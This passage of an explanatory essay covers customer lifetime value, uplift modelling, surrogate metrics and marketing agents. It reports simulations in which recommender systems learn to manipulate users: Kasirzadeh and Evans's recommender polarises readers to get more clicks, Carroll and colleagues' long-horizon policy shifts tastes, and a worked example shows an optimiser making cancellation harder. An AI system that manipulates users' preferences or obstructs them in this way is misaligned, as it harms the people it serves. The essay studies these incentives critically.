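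In a simulator built from public Kuaishou data, counting future sessions reduced the average return time from 2.00 to 1.96 days, and the techniques for noise, bias and delay reduced it further to 1.89. In the live app, the gains over the existing method levelled off after about 100 days, with people opening the app 0.45% more often and 0.2% more people using it each day. At the 320 million daily users Kuaishou had in late 2021, the 0.2% increase would be about 640,000 people. The company then launched the system fully. Cai and colleagues write that retention reflects user satisfaction, though return times alone can't confirm that.

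### Uplift and the customers who leave when contacted

Many marketing decisions are simpler than running a video feed. For example, a firm might have one retention offer and need to choose which customers get it. Uplift modelling estimates how much the offer changes each customer's behaviour compared with doing nothing. If the outcome is lifetime value, uplift is the Q value of contacting the customer minus the Q value of leaving them alone.

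The earlier two customers were worth $400 and $100, and their chances of leaving were 5% and 50%. Suppose a $5 phone call would lower those chances to 2% and 48%. The call would add $12 of expected value for the $400 customer but only $2 for the other, so the firm should call only the $400 customer, even though that customer was less likely to leave.

Marketers sort customers into four groups by how they would respond:

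| Group | If contacted | If left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Persuadables | Stay | Leave |
| Sure things | Stay | Stay |
| Lost causes | Leave | Leave |
| Sleeping dogs | Leave | Stay |

Only the persuadables, who stay if contacted and leave otherwise, are worth contacting. A discount for a sure thing gives away money because that customer would stay anyway, and a message to a lost cause is wasted because that customer will leave regardless. Sleeping dogs are customers who leave because they were contacted. A subscriber who has stopped watching films may be one of them, because an email about new releases could remind them to cancel. An uplift model trained on retention would learn not to contact such customers, and the firm would profit from their continued payments.

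A firm can't observe which group a customer belongs to, because it either contacts them or doesn't, and even a randomised trial measures only the overall effect of contact. Suppose 70% of contacted customers stay, compared with 68% of the rest. That could mean 2% are persuadables and none are sleeping dogs, or 12% are persuadables and 10% are sleeping dogs. In the second case, a campaign aimed only at the persuadables would gain far more, but the firm would have to find traits that separate the two groups. A common method trains one model on the contacted customers and another on the rest, then subtracts their predictions. Each model has its own errors, and the true difference is often small, so individual uplift scores can be very noisy.

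### Surrogates for long-term value

Retention experiments need many users as well as a lot of time. By a standard rule of thumb, a firm needs about 15 million users in each group to reliably detect a rise in retention from 60% to 60.05%. Firms therefore often use a surrogate, a quick measurement that stands in for a slow outcome. For example, watch time today might stand in for whether someone is still a user next year.

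Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has tried several short-term measures as stand-ins for long-term retention. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) trained a recommender to predict whether people would return to a saved image, on the theory that such visits build retention. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited images rose by 0.95% to 1.42%, and the number of active users rose by about 0.1%. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) uses a measure called "Successful Sessions", which correlates with weekly use and with the number of days people were active in the past two weeks. The correlation is statistically significant, but with so many users even a weak one would be. It also doesn't show that more of these sessions would make people stay, since people who like Pinterest would have more good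 sessions and return more often anyway.

At Kuaishou, *SWIM* (2026) tested a new way to choose between candidate lists of videos. Over seven days, time in the app rose by 0.351%, or about 25 seconds a day for someone who spends two hours a day there. The company's measure of use over the following week rose by only 0.048%, with a confidence interval from 0.01% to 0.09%. A firm that used time in the app as a surrogate for later use, and assumed both had risen equally, would have overestimated the gain in later use by a factor of about seven.

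A surrogate is safe to optimise only if the action affects the long-term outcome through the surrogate alone. The two promotions fail this test. If the surrogate is this period's margin, heavy promotion looks better because margin leaves out the direct effect on retention. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler failure on streaming platforms. A change can look good in the short term and neutral in the long term but lower total value because some users leave.

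Suppose 2,000 viewers each watch ten hours a week, and half of them get a new autoplay feature. Their viewing rises to eleven hours each, then falls back to ten as the novelty wears off. By then, 50 of them have cancelled in annoyance, so the group watches 9,500 hours a week in total, compared with 10,000 in the group without autoplay. Comparing average viewing among the remaining users would miss this loss, because the average is ten hours in both groups. Simionato and colleagues propose estimating the change in users' remaining lifetime value alongside the long-term effect on engagement, to account for such cancellations.

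### Agents that run the marketing

Automated agents now make some of these decisions with little supervision. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) reports an 11-month randomised trial at a delivery app, covering about 8.8 million people who had stopped using it. For nine-tenths of them, an agent chose the content of each message, when to send it, and whether to use a phone notification, email or text, while the rest got the app's usual messages. Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler all work for Aampe, whose agents the trial tested.

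The agents build messages only from parts that human marketers supply, such as greetings, offers and tones of voice. To decide what to try, an agent keeps a range of plausible values for each option, draws a value at random from each range, and takes the option with the highest draw. The agents therefore still try options whose value is uncertain, which provides the variety that the charity's records lacked. The reward combines events such as opening the app and buying something, and includes a correction intended to count only behaviour that the messages caused.

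In the first four months, while marketers actively managed the system, days on which people opened the app from a notification rose by 65.3%. Days with a purchase rose by only 0.3%, give or take 0.24 points. Over the next seven months, the agents worked alone with a fixed library of parts. The gain in opens was still 57%, but the gain in purchases was 0.2%, give or take 0.27, which is consistent with no effect. Gains were declining towards the end. The agents were very good at getting people to tap on notifications, but the evidence that they brought in extra business is much weaker.

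Jeunen and colleagues expect language models to write the message parts next, and cite PushGen, a 2025 system from Kuaishou that generates phone notifications with a language model. Such an agent could then compose a new message for each person instead of choosing from an approved list, which would remove the main limit on what it can say to a customer.

Conversational systems can also learn from what users do after a reply. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) trained one on frequent signals from user behaviour because the outcomes that mattered were too rare to learn from directly. In a three-week live test with about 6,700 users in each group, the share who returned within seven days was 2.6 percentage points higher than with the existing system. Total conversation time didn't change significantly, and sessions were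 19% shorter. A firm using conversation time as its surrogate would have missed the improvement in retention. The test was too short to show whether the additional returning users were still active months later.

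## When does a customer become more profitable by being worse off?

The shop in the promotion example did best by promoting lightly, which made each customer worth about $13.79. Now suppose that the shop sells by subscription at $10 a period, of which it keeps $2, and that its learning system can try two more actions. It can improve the product, which costs $0.50 per customer per period and raises retention from 90% to 95%. Or it can make cancelling difficult, which raises retention to the same 95% and costs nothing. With γ = 0.95, the lifetime values are

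improve: 1.50 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ $15.38

obstruct: 2 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ $20.51

If the system can vary the cancellation page, it will make cancelling harder even though nobody asked it to, as with the film service's cancellation screens. Even a free improvement would only do as well as this obstruction.

A customer who pays the $10 for a service worth $4 to them loses $6 a period. At 90% retention they make ten payments on average and lose $60, and at 95% they make twenty and lose $120. If we discount the customer's losses at the same rate as the shop's profits, obstruction costs this customer about $20 and earns the shop about $6.70. Most of the loss is waste, because the shop spends $8 a period supplying something worth $4.

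Making cancellation harder doesn't change what a customer who values the service at $12 does, because they have no reason to cancel. The extra retention comes entirely from people who were trying to leave. A better product can keep people by changing their minds about whether the service is worth the price, and it also benefits those who would have stayed anyway.

### Four conditions for agreement

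CLV and customer welfare rise and fall together when customers know what they are getting, can leave easily, have stable wants and have real alternatives. Customers who are getting a bad deal will then notice, switch to another firm and not regret it the next day. The firm can raise retention only by offering better value for money, and it can't use the obstruction in the example because leaving is easy.

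Even then, the two match only in direction. A firm with loyal customers will still raise its price until too many of them leave, so it may keep most of the value it creates. But it can't gain by making the service worse while charging the same, because fewer customers would stay. Any of the four conditions can fail on its own, and economists and computer scientists have modeled what firms do when one does.

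### Customers who expect to cancel

Customers sometimes stay even when leaving takes little effort. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) followed 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. The monthly contract renewed until the member cancelled in person or in writing. The annual contract cost ten times the monthly fee and expired at the end of the year. At two of the clubs, people could instead buy a ten-visit pass for $100 without becoming members. About 89% of the members in the study started on the monthly contract.

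Members who paid the full monthly price went 4.4 times a month on average in their first six months, and so paid $17.27 a visit. Four in five would have paid less for the same visits with the $10-a-visit pass. Over a whole membership they spent about $1,420 on average, about $600 more than they would have with the pass.

The members probably expected to go more often than they did. DellaVigna and Malmendier asked 48 people in a Californian shopping mall how often they would visit their gym in the next month. The average answer was 9.5, while average monthly attendance at the three clubs was 4.17. The comparison is rough, since the people in the mall weren't members of those clubs, but it would explain why members chose the contract. At $10 a visit, 9.5 visits would cost $95, which is more than the monthly fee of about $75, but 4.17 visits would cost only about $42.

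Members also misjudged how soon they would quit. Monthly members kept their contracts for an average of 2.31 full months after their last visit, which cost them $187. Cancelling would have taken time worth less than $15. Monthly members had paid extra for the freedom to leave at any time, yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to still belong after a year. By the 27th month, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Annual members also overpaid per visit in the first year, but over the whole membership they lost nothing on average compared with the pass. Annual contracts ended unless members renewed them, so members who had stopped going did not keep paying after the contract ended.

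Other explanations account for some of these findings. People may buy a membership to push themselves to exercise, which would explain the high price per visit but not the payments after they had stopped going. Forgetting to cancel explains the late payments but not the optimistic forecasts. Pressure from sales staff could explain most of the findings, though DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence is the simplest explanation. The $600 figure compares two ways of paying for the same visits, so it doesn't mean that members would have been better off never joining.

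An earlier theoretical paper by the same two economists, *Contract Design and Self Control* (2004), derives the most profitable contracts for customers who overestimate their self-control. For activities that are unpleasant now but beneficial later, such as exercise, the firm should charge less per use than its cost. Customers expect to go often, so they value free visits at more than the club spends providing them. For things that are pleasant now but costly later, such as spending on a credit card, the firm should charge more per use than its cost, because customers underestimate how much they will use them. In both cases, it should add switching costs and charge its fees late in the contract, because customers underestimate how likely they are to renew.

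In this model, weak self-control lowers a customer's welfare only if the customer is naive about it. People who know they procrastinate will look for a contract that expires, and firms will sell them one. So the firm's extra profit comes from customers' mistaken forecasts of their own behaviour, and a firm that corrected those forecasts would give up that profit.

### Hidden prices in a competitive market

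A rival may not be able to take customers from a firm by pointing out the customer mistakes that the firm profits from. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why this can happen even with many competitors and free advertising.

In Gabaix and Laibson's example, it costs Hilton $100 to supply a hotel room. Guests don't think about extras such as parking and the phone when they book, but end up spending $20 on them, and the extras cost Hilton nothing. Competition forces Hilton's total revenue down to its costs, so it advertises the room at $80. A rival called Transparent charges $100 with free extras, and warns the public about Hilton's. A guest who hears the warning can go to Transparent for $100, or book Hilton's $80 room and avoid the extras by bringing a mobile phone and taking a taxi. Avoiding them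 is about $10 worth of trouble, so Hilton is still the better deal, at $90. The warning has helped the guest, cost Hilton $20 and earned Transparent nothing. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". A customer who learns to avoid the extra charges becomes less profitable to every firm, so no firm has a reason to teach them.

The result depends on how many guests overlook the extras. If 60% do, average spending on extras is $12 and the room costs $88. An informed guest at Hilton bears a total cost of $98, including the trouble, and still prefers it to Transparent. If only 40% overlook them, the room costs $92, the informed guest's total is $102, and Transparent wins. In general, hiding the price survives when

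share of unaware customers > cost of avoiding the extra / price of the extra

which here is 10/20, or one half.

At 60%, the unaware guest pays $108 and earns Hilton $8, while the informed guest pays $88 for the same kind of room and costs Hilton $12. The gains and losses cancel out across all guests, so the hotel makes no more money overall than it would with honest prices. But a model of individual CLV would score the unaware guest higher, as it would the forgetful film subscriber. Gabaix and Laibson assume that hotels can't identify informed guests and turn them away. A firm with good individual forecasts might be able to do so, at least in part, and those guests would then lose their cheap rooms.

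This works only if customers are unaware of the extra, not merely unsure of its price. People who know a price is missing will assume it is high, so a firm gains nothing by hiding it. Gabaix and Laibson cite a survey in which only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine. Low awareness doesn't prove that firms hid the price, since some costs are hard to find out anyway. But on Hewlett-Packard's website at the time, it took more clicks to get from a printer's page to the cost of printing than to any other fact about the printer.

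### Impulses and considered preferences

Customers can know everything about a product, be free to leave, and still use more of it than they would like. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party guest who keeps eating crisps. A kind host who sees the empty bowl may refill it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling the bowl would be right if it had held salad.

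Their model splits the user of a feed into an impulsive "system 1" and a "system 2" that looks ahead. Each item is worth v on average to system 2 until the user has had enough, and nothing after that. After each item, the probability that the user still wants more is q. Each item also uses time that would be worth W elsewhere. With probability p, an item appeals to system 1, and the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to leave. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, knowing what will happen if it does.

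On average the user sees 1/(1 − q) items that they want and then p/(1 − p) that they don't, so the expected benefit of a visit is

(v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

Take v = 2 and W = 1. The table shows what happens as the platform changes its content.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 9 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.944 | 0.50 | 19 | 17 |
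| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these changes lengthen the visit from 11 items to 19. One nearly doubles the user's benefit and the other removes almost all of it, but a platform that measures only the length of visits can't distinguish them. In the last row, a visit would last more than 21 items and leave the user worse off than not going, so system 2 keeps the user away. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some people are among a platform's heaviest users until the day they delete their accounts.

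A system that maximised CLV over a long horizon would avoid that last row, because a user who has quit is worth nothing. But if revenue rises with the number of items seen, the system would stop just short of it, at a p of about 0.909. The user would then keep coming back and see almost 20 items per visit, but get almost no benefit.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform tries to make users happy but goes wrong because it treats what they do as evidence of what they want. They also count system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, which is a value judgement, though close to the idea of welfare as a judgement people would stand by when informed. The user's two sets of preferences stay fixed, so the harm doesn't depend on the system changing what anyone wants.

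### Products that look better than they are

The remaining condition is that customers know what they are getting. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that offers a user one product at a time, either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0). A user who buys a bad product eventually gets bad news about it, but some bad products are "glossy" at first, and no bad news arrives until the gloss wears off. One example in the paper is a mobile game with a polished trailer and easy early wins that later charges for progress.

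The user pays what they think the product is worth. Suppose they think it is equally likely to be good or bad, and know that half of all bad products start out glossy. At first they pay 0.50. As time passes without bad news, they become more confident that the product is good, because a bad product without gloss would probably have produced bad news by now. Their estimate, and so the price, rises towards 0.67.

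Now suppose the platform learns from similar users' behaviour which products are glossy. Two products look identical to this user, but one is glossy and therefore certainly bad. The other isn't glossy, so it is good with probability two thirds. If gloss lasts for years, the platform offers the bad product, because its price can rise for a long time with no risk of bad news, whereas the better product has a one in three chance of turning out bad fairly soon. The user ends up paying as much as 0.67 for a worthless product.

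If gloss lasts only days, the platform does the opposite. The glossy product is sure to disappoint soon and the other probably won't, so the platform steers the user to the better one. The user pays 0.50 at first for something worth 0.67 on average, a better deal than a platform without the data would offer. In both cases the platform has the same information and the same objective, which is essentially CLV with an unlimited horizon. A longer horizon makes a firm more careful only if customers find out that a product is bad soon enough to affect the firm's profits.

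Offering more products can make users worse off. At the odds above, one product in four is glossy, so a platform with three products has a 58% chance of having at least one glossy product to push, and a platform with ten has a 94% chance. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that adding products lowers the user's welfare when gloss lasts long enough, the products look about equally promising and the platform already has enough products.

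### Reputation, competition and learning

The best reply to all this is that $20.51 is the value of a customer who has already signed up, and an obstructive shop may get fewer of those. Former customers complain, reviewers warn people off, and a rival advertises one-click cancellation. Since each customer is worth $15.38 to a shop that improves its product, obstruction earns less in total if it reduces sign-ups by more than a quarter. A system trained on existing customers would miss this because people who never signed up aren't in its data, but the owners would notice the falling sales.

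Some economists have made versions of this argument about hidden prices. Ayres and Nalebuff, whom Gabaix and Laibson cite, suggested in 2003 that firms with expensive extras are themselves partly short-sighted and would earn more from a good reputation. Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that a manufacturer could charge more for its equipment and less for supplies, tell buyers the total was lower, and keep some of the savings as profit.

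Shapiro's argument fails in the hotel example because informed guests can easily avoid the extras. If avoiding them took $18 worth of trouble instead of $10, hotels would keep hiding the price only if more than 90% of guests were unaware. Competition therefore protects customers fairly well against charges that are hard to avoid even when known, provided that enough customers know about them, but less well against charges that informed customers can easily avoid.

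Another reason gym members are hard for an honest rival to win over is that they believe they will cancel on time, so they don't expect to need the easy cancellation it advertises. A gym's bad reputation would deter them only if they thought the complaints applied to people like themselves.

Competition works better in the model of the feed. If a rival raises the value of the user's time from 1 to 1.5, the user will tolerate an average of only 3.3 unwanted items per visit before staying away, down from 10, so the platform has to become easier to put down. But the user must judge, on reflection, that the rival is better. Another feed that is just as hard to put down doesn't raise the value of leaving.

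Acemoglu and colleagues model a single platform, so they don't test competition directly. Makhdoumi said in Fuqua School of Business' *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers* that competition might even make the problem worse, since someone who joins several platforms gives each of them data to exploit. The model's result depends more on another assumption, that users don't ask why the platform is offering them a particular product. If users treated any offer other than the product they already rated highest as a sign of manipulation, the platform couldn't use its extra information at all, even to help them.

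The last protection, learning by customers, is probably the strongest of the three. Gabaix and Laibson extend their model to customers who choose a firm once and then face the same fee repeatedly. For example, a bank account might have ten occasions for a $20 fee that takes $10 of effort to avoid. If unaware customers pay the fee eight times before they catch on, banks in the model will hide it only if more than 62.5% of customers start out unaware. If customers catch on after five payments or fewer, banks won't hide the fee even if every customer starts out unaware. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence from banking that customers pay fewer of these fees the longer they have had an account.

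Users can also try to teach the algorithm. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model of Kleinberg and colleagues to users who refuse tempting content to get better recommendations later. For example, a person might want calm music while working but get drawn in by a favourite singer. If the singer's songs keep them listening three times as long as calm music does, they have to turn the singer down more than two thirds of the time before an engagement-maximising system would switch to calm music. Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now, so the effort is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead. Others keep getting the content that maximises engagement. A button for signalling disinterest greatly reduces the foresight users need, even if it takes an extra click.

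But learning protects customers only if it keeps up with the firm's new tricks. Gabaix and Laibson expect each hidden fee to fade as customers learn about it, but they also expect new customers to arrive, old ones to forget, and firms to invent new fees. Similarly, Makhdoumi argues that platforms can switch to another glossy product once the user has seen through the last one. Each customer has to discover these tricks from their own experience, while a system can find new ones by testing offers on millions of people.

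## Can a system raise lifetime value by changing what customers want?

The shop that promotes lightly gives up a dollar today because it counts what the customer will spend later. Counting later spending can also give a system a less welcome incentive, which is to change what customers want. If its actions can make customers easier to satisfy, or make a product harder for them to do without, the system has a reason to lose some money now to bring that about. Researchers call a change in what a person wants an induced preference shift when the system's own actions cause it.

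### A two-period example

Suppose a free video app earns its money from advertisements. One user likes cookery videos, and showing them earns the app $2 a month. The same user has no interest in watching strangers open packs of collectable cards, so a month of those videos earns nothing. But by the end of that month the user has acquired the taste, and from then on card videos earn $5 a month because the user watches far more of them. With γ = 0.95, two months are worth

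cookery: 2 + 0.95 × 2 = $3.90

cards: 0 + 0.95 × 5 = $4.75

A system that counts only the first month shows cookery, because cookery earns $2 that month and cards earn nothing. A system that counts both months shows cards, as it would for any γ above two thirds.

The month of card videos might not change the user's taste. Suppose the app goes back to cookery when it doesn't. Over two months, the attempt pays only if it has at least a 70% chance of working. Over twelve months, a chance of about 8% is enough, because the app loses $2 once and, if the attempt works, gains $3 every month after that.

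The user's lifetime value would be the same whether the new taste was for opera, which they might be glad to have acquired, or for something they later struggled to give up. In both cases the user's wants change, which doesn't happen to the user torn between impulse and reflection.

### Simulated recommenders

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that keeping a system short-sighted doesn't always remove the problem. An incentive can be present without affecting what a system does. They call an incentive *revealed* if the training method would find the rewarded behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the trained system behaves that way. Engineers can leave an incentive in place and rely on the training method not to reveal it.

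Their test was a repeated game in which cooperating lowers a learner's current score by half a point and raises its next score by a whole point. They set γ to 0, so only the current score counted, and learners trained in the ordinary way defected, as expected. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often came to cooperate. Each was still trained only on its current score, but those that had been cooperating tended to have higher scores when the worst were replaced. Even without a population, Q-learning with γ = 0 cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three runs out of five.

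A firm might test several versions of a recommender for a month and keep the one with the most returning users. This selects for results over a month, even if the firm trained every version to maximise results over a shorter period. The recommender could therefore pick up long-horizon behaviour that nobody asked for.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. A small neural network predicts what kind of article each user will click, and the service puts an article at the top of the page. Seeing that article always raises the user's interest in its topic, and users who like what they see come back more often. The service can therefore score well by predicting its users better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. In 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy sooner than ordinary training, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster.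 After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. When the two methods were compared at the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change above 60% accuracy and less below it. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the changes in users into the simulation. They tested whether the training method could make those changes larger.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a system that counts future reward to get as many clicks as possible. It recommends 30 political articles in a row to one user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Whenever users with a leaning see an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click articles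 from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. This rule simplifies a finding from social media research that seeing opposing views can make people more polarised.

The system was trained with Q-learning on five simulated users, ranging from strong left to strong right. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed the left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed which way they leaned. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked them. In the second half it recommended left-wing articles, which the users were now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't try to polarise the centrist, whose clicking habits its recommendations couldn't change.

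Like the month of card videos, the detour accepts an early loss for a later gain. Each right-wing article shown to the strong left user reduces expected clicks by 0.3, so eight of them reduce expected clicks by 2.4. If those eight raised the user's chance of clicking left-wing articles to 75%, the last 15 articles would bring in about 5.3 extra clicks.

Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits user tampering if the same training would have produced a different policy in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. This definition doesn't depend on what the system is trying to do, and their recommender meets it. But tampering earned the system surprisingly few extra clicks. A crude policy that recommended at random for the first ten articles, then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned a similar number. Repeated training still kept producing the polarising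 policy, so a firm can't assume that a system won't manipulate its users just because it gains little by doing so.

The simulation closest to a commercial feed is in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which calls long-horizon recommenders "LTV systems". Each simulated user's taste is a direction on a circle, and the closer an item lies to that direction, the more it is worth to the user. Users gradually adjust their tastes towards what they expect the recommender to offer, because it is convenient to like what is available. Users whose tastes lie in some parts of the circle also choose more predictably, which lets the recommender get more engagement from them.

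Carroll and colleagues trained one policy to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise long-run engagement. They scored the items users chose against three sets of tastes: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations. Another version of the long-run policy also earned reward for items that suited the last two sets, which penalised it for shifting users away from those tastes.

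| Tastes used to judge the items | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon policy raised engagement by 31%, but its value to users, judged by their original tastes, was slightly negative. The short-horizon policy moved users towards the same part of the circle, though not as far. The penalty kept users much closer to where they would otherwise have been, but engagement was 30% lower than under the long-horizon policy. Carroll and colleagues describe that reduction as slight, though a firm probably wouldn't.

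A firm can't directly observe the tastes needed to fill in such a table, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from records of what users saw and chose. The model ranked the penalised and unpenalised long-horizon policies correctly, but it underestimated the harm of the unpenalised one, scoring it 1.28 by original tastes instead of −0.08. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the environment so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. Such a system wouldn't do so in every real setting.

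### How far ahead should the system look?

Some researchers recommend short horizons to prevent manipulation, and others recommend long ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* how both can be right. A longer horizon lets a system learn forms of influence that take many steps, and gives it more time to recover the reward it sacrifices to influence people. But it also makes the system account for later losses. For example, clickbait is the best choice for a system that looks one step ahead, because people click on it. A system that looks further ahead would also count the clicks it loses once people stop trusting its recommendations. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

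Carroll and colleagues analyze a simplified case in which a person can have one of two sets of wants and can't go back after changing. They prove that if the system can earn a higher long-run average reward from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, then changing the person is the best policy once the horizon is long enough, however much reward the system loses at first.

Discounting limits how much the app will spend on changing what customers want. With γ = 0.95, an extra $1 a month forever, starting next month, is worth $19 today, so the app would spend at most $19 to produce it. With γ = 0.99, it would spend up to $99. If a firm raises γ so that its system takes better care of customers' future business, it also raises the amount the system will spend on changing what those customers want.

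### Which preferences count?

The long-horizon policy in the 2022 simulation looks best or worst depending on which row of the table you read. Choosing a row means deciding which version of a customer's preferences should count when the system has changed them. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight answers to this question and find problems with all of them.

In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would currently rate being shown them at −100. If the system shows them anyway, he becomes a believer and rates each further showing at +100. His ratings at the time add up to −100 after one showing, zero after two and +100 after three, so a system that maximizes this total over at least three steps would convert him. CLV works the same way, because a firm collects whatever the customer is willing to pay at the time, regardless of what the customer would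 have thought before changing.

Serving Bob's original wants would protect him, but the same rule would harm Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it and would hate being one. A system that serves his original wants will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he gets. The rule would also keep Bob a believer if he was already one when the system first measured his preferences.

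| Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system converts Bob if it looks at least three steps ahead |
| The person at the end | The system converts Bob even in a single step, because his earlier objection doesn't count |
| The person at the start | The system pushes Derek into poetry, and can lock in views that people would have outgrown |
| The person they would have become without the system | The system can't help anyone improve on that, and may still push Derek |
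| The person at each moment, provided their wants develop as they would have without the system | Often the system can only do nothing |
| The person at each moment, looking one step ahead | The system still uses clickbait, and is less capable |
| One version of the person, chosen as the authority | Someone has to choose the version, and the system may still push Derek |
| Every version the person could become, each of whom must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Often the system can only do nothing |

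The most careful of these rules requires every version of a person to agree. It permits influence that no version the person might become would regret, such as teaching them something all those versions would value. But Bob wants the conspiracy theories as a believer but not as a sceptic, so the rule only allows the system to leave him alone. A firm that followed this rule might find that it shouldn't build the product at all.

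A better formula probably can't separate good influence from bad, because both can produce the same numbers. If Bob's story were about opera instead of conspiracy theories, many people would think he had benefited. Defining customer welfare by people's informed judgement means choosing one version of the person as the authority. That works for a customer who would be angry to learn how an app had changed their tastes, but it gives less guidance about one who learned exactly how it happened and was happy with the result.

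Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which preferences count. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a newer proposal, would allow some influence but limit how far preferences may move, both in a single step and in total, compared with a baseline such as minimal intervention. Someone would have to decide how high to set these limits. A new love of opera and a new gambling habit would also count the same if they were equally far from where the person started.

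### Do real recommenders change people?

All three simulations contain users whose wants change in a way the recommender can use, and other assumptions give other results. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a user's opinion lies between −1 and 1. Someone who starts at x and always clicks on articles with slant u ends up at

ηx + (1 − η)u

where η measures how firmly they hold on to their original view. With η = 0.6, a person who starts firmly against a bill, at −1, and sees only articles in favour of it, at +1, drifts to −0.2. But a person who clicks less and less goes back to −1. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) finds that people who care enough about keeping their opinions are better off with the second habit in the long run, although they eventually stop clicking altogether. Influencing users like these would cost the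 firm the very engagement it was after.

The difficulty remains when language models, rather than equations, simulate users. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users saw only action and horror films, and after about 20 pages of recommendations they tended to rate those genres higher than before. The result matches a known effect of repeated exposure on people, but the language model's training data may have included descriptions of that effect, and the paper calls for more validation.

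An incentive to influence people is therefore different from the ability to influence them, and both are different from observed influence. Ability depends on how much people can change and on whether the training method leads the system to learn how to change them. To observe influence, researchers need a comparison group, as a firm does when it measures a promotion's effect. The simulations establish the incentive, but the simulated systems' ability is built in as an assumption.

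*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct test of whether video recommendations can change people's views, and it found very little effect. The researchers built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people, using videos about gun control and the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, people started with one video and then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations, watching up to five in all. Some people got recommendations split evenly between the two sides, while others got three out of four on the same side as the video they had just watched. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

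The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their opinions about policy, hostility towards the other party or trust in the media. The starting video had some effect on moderates, so the surveys could detect at least some changes. People watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from longer use or on small groups of vulnerable people. They also cite a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges towards balanced news changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

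This is good evidence that recommendations don't easily change political opinions. It is weaker evidence about a system that maximises CLV, because nobody trained the slanted recommender to influence anyone. It applied one fixed rule to everybody for less than half an hour, whereas a long-horizon system could spend months learning which videos affect which people. Changing what people like to watch would also raise CLV more than changing their views on the minimum wage, and tastes may well be easier to change.

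Feelings seem easier to move than opinions. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared tweets chosen by an engagement-based ranking with the latest tweets in chronological order. The engagement-based tweets made readers feel 0.27 standard deviations angrier and 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents. These were reactions to particular tweets, so they don't show that anyone's outlook changed for good. Commenting on an experiment with X feeds during the 2024 US election, an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain similarly said that changing how much political animosity people see has a measurable effect, whereas changing the mix of ideologies often does little. The expert also warned that the study measured only short-term effects, at the most heated point of an election.

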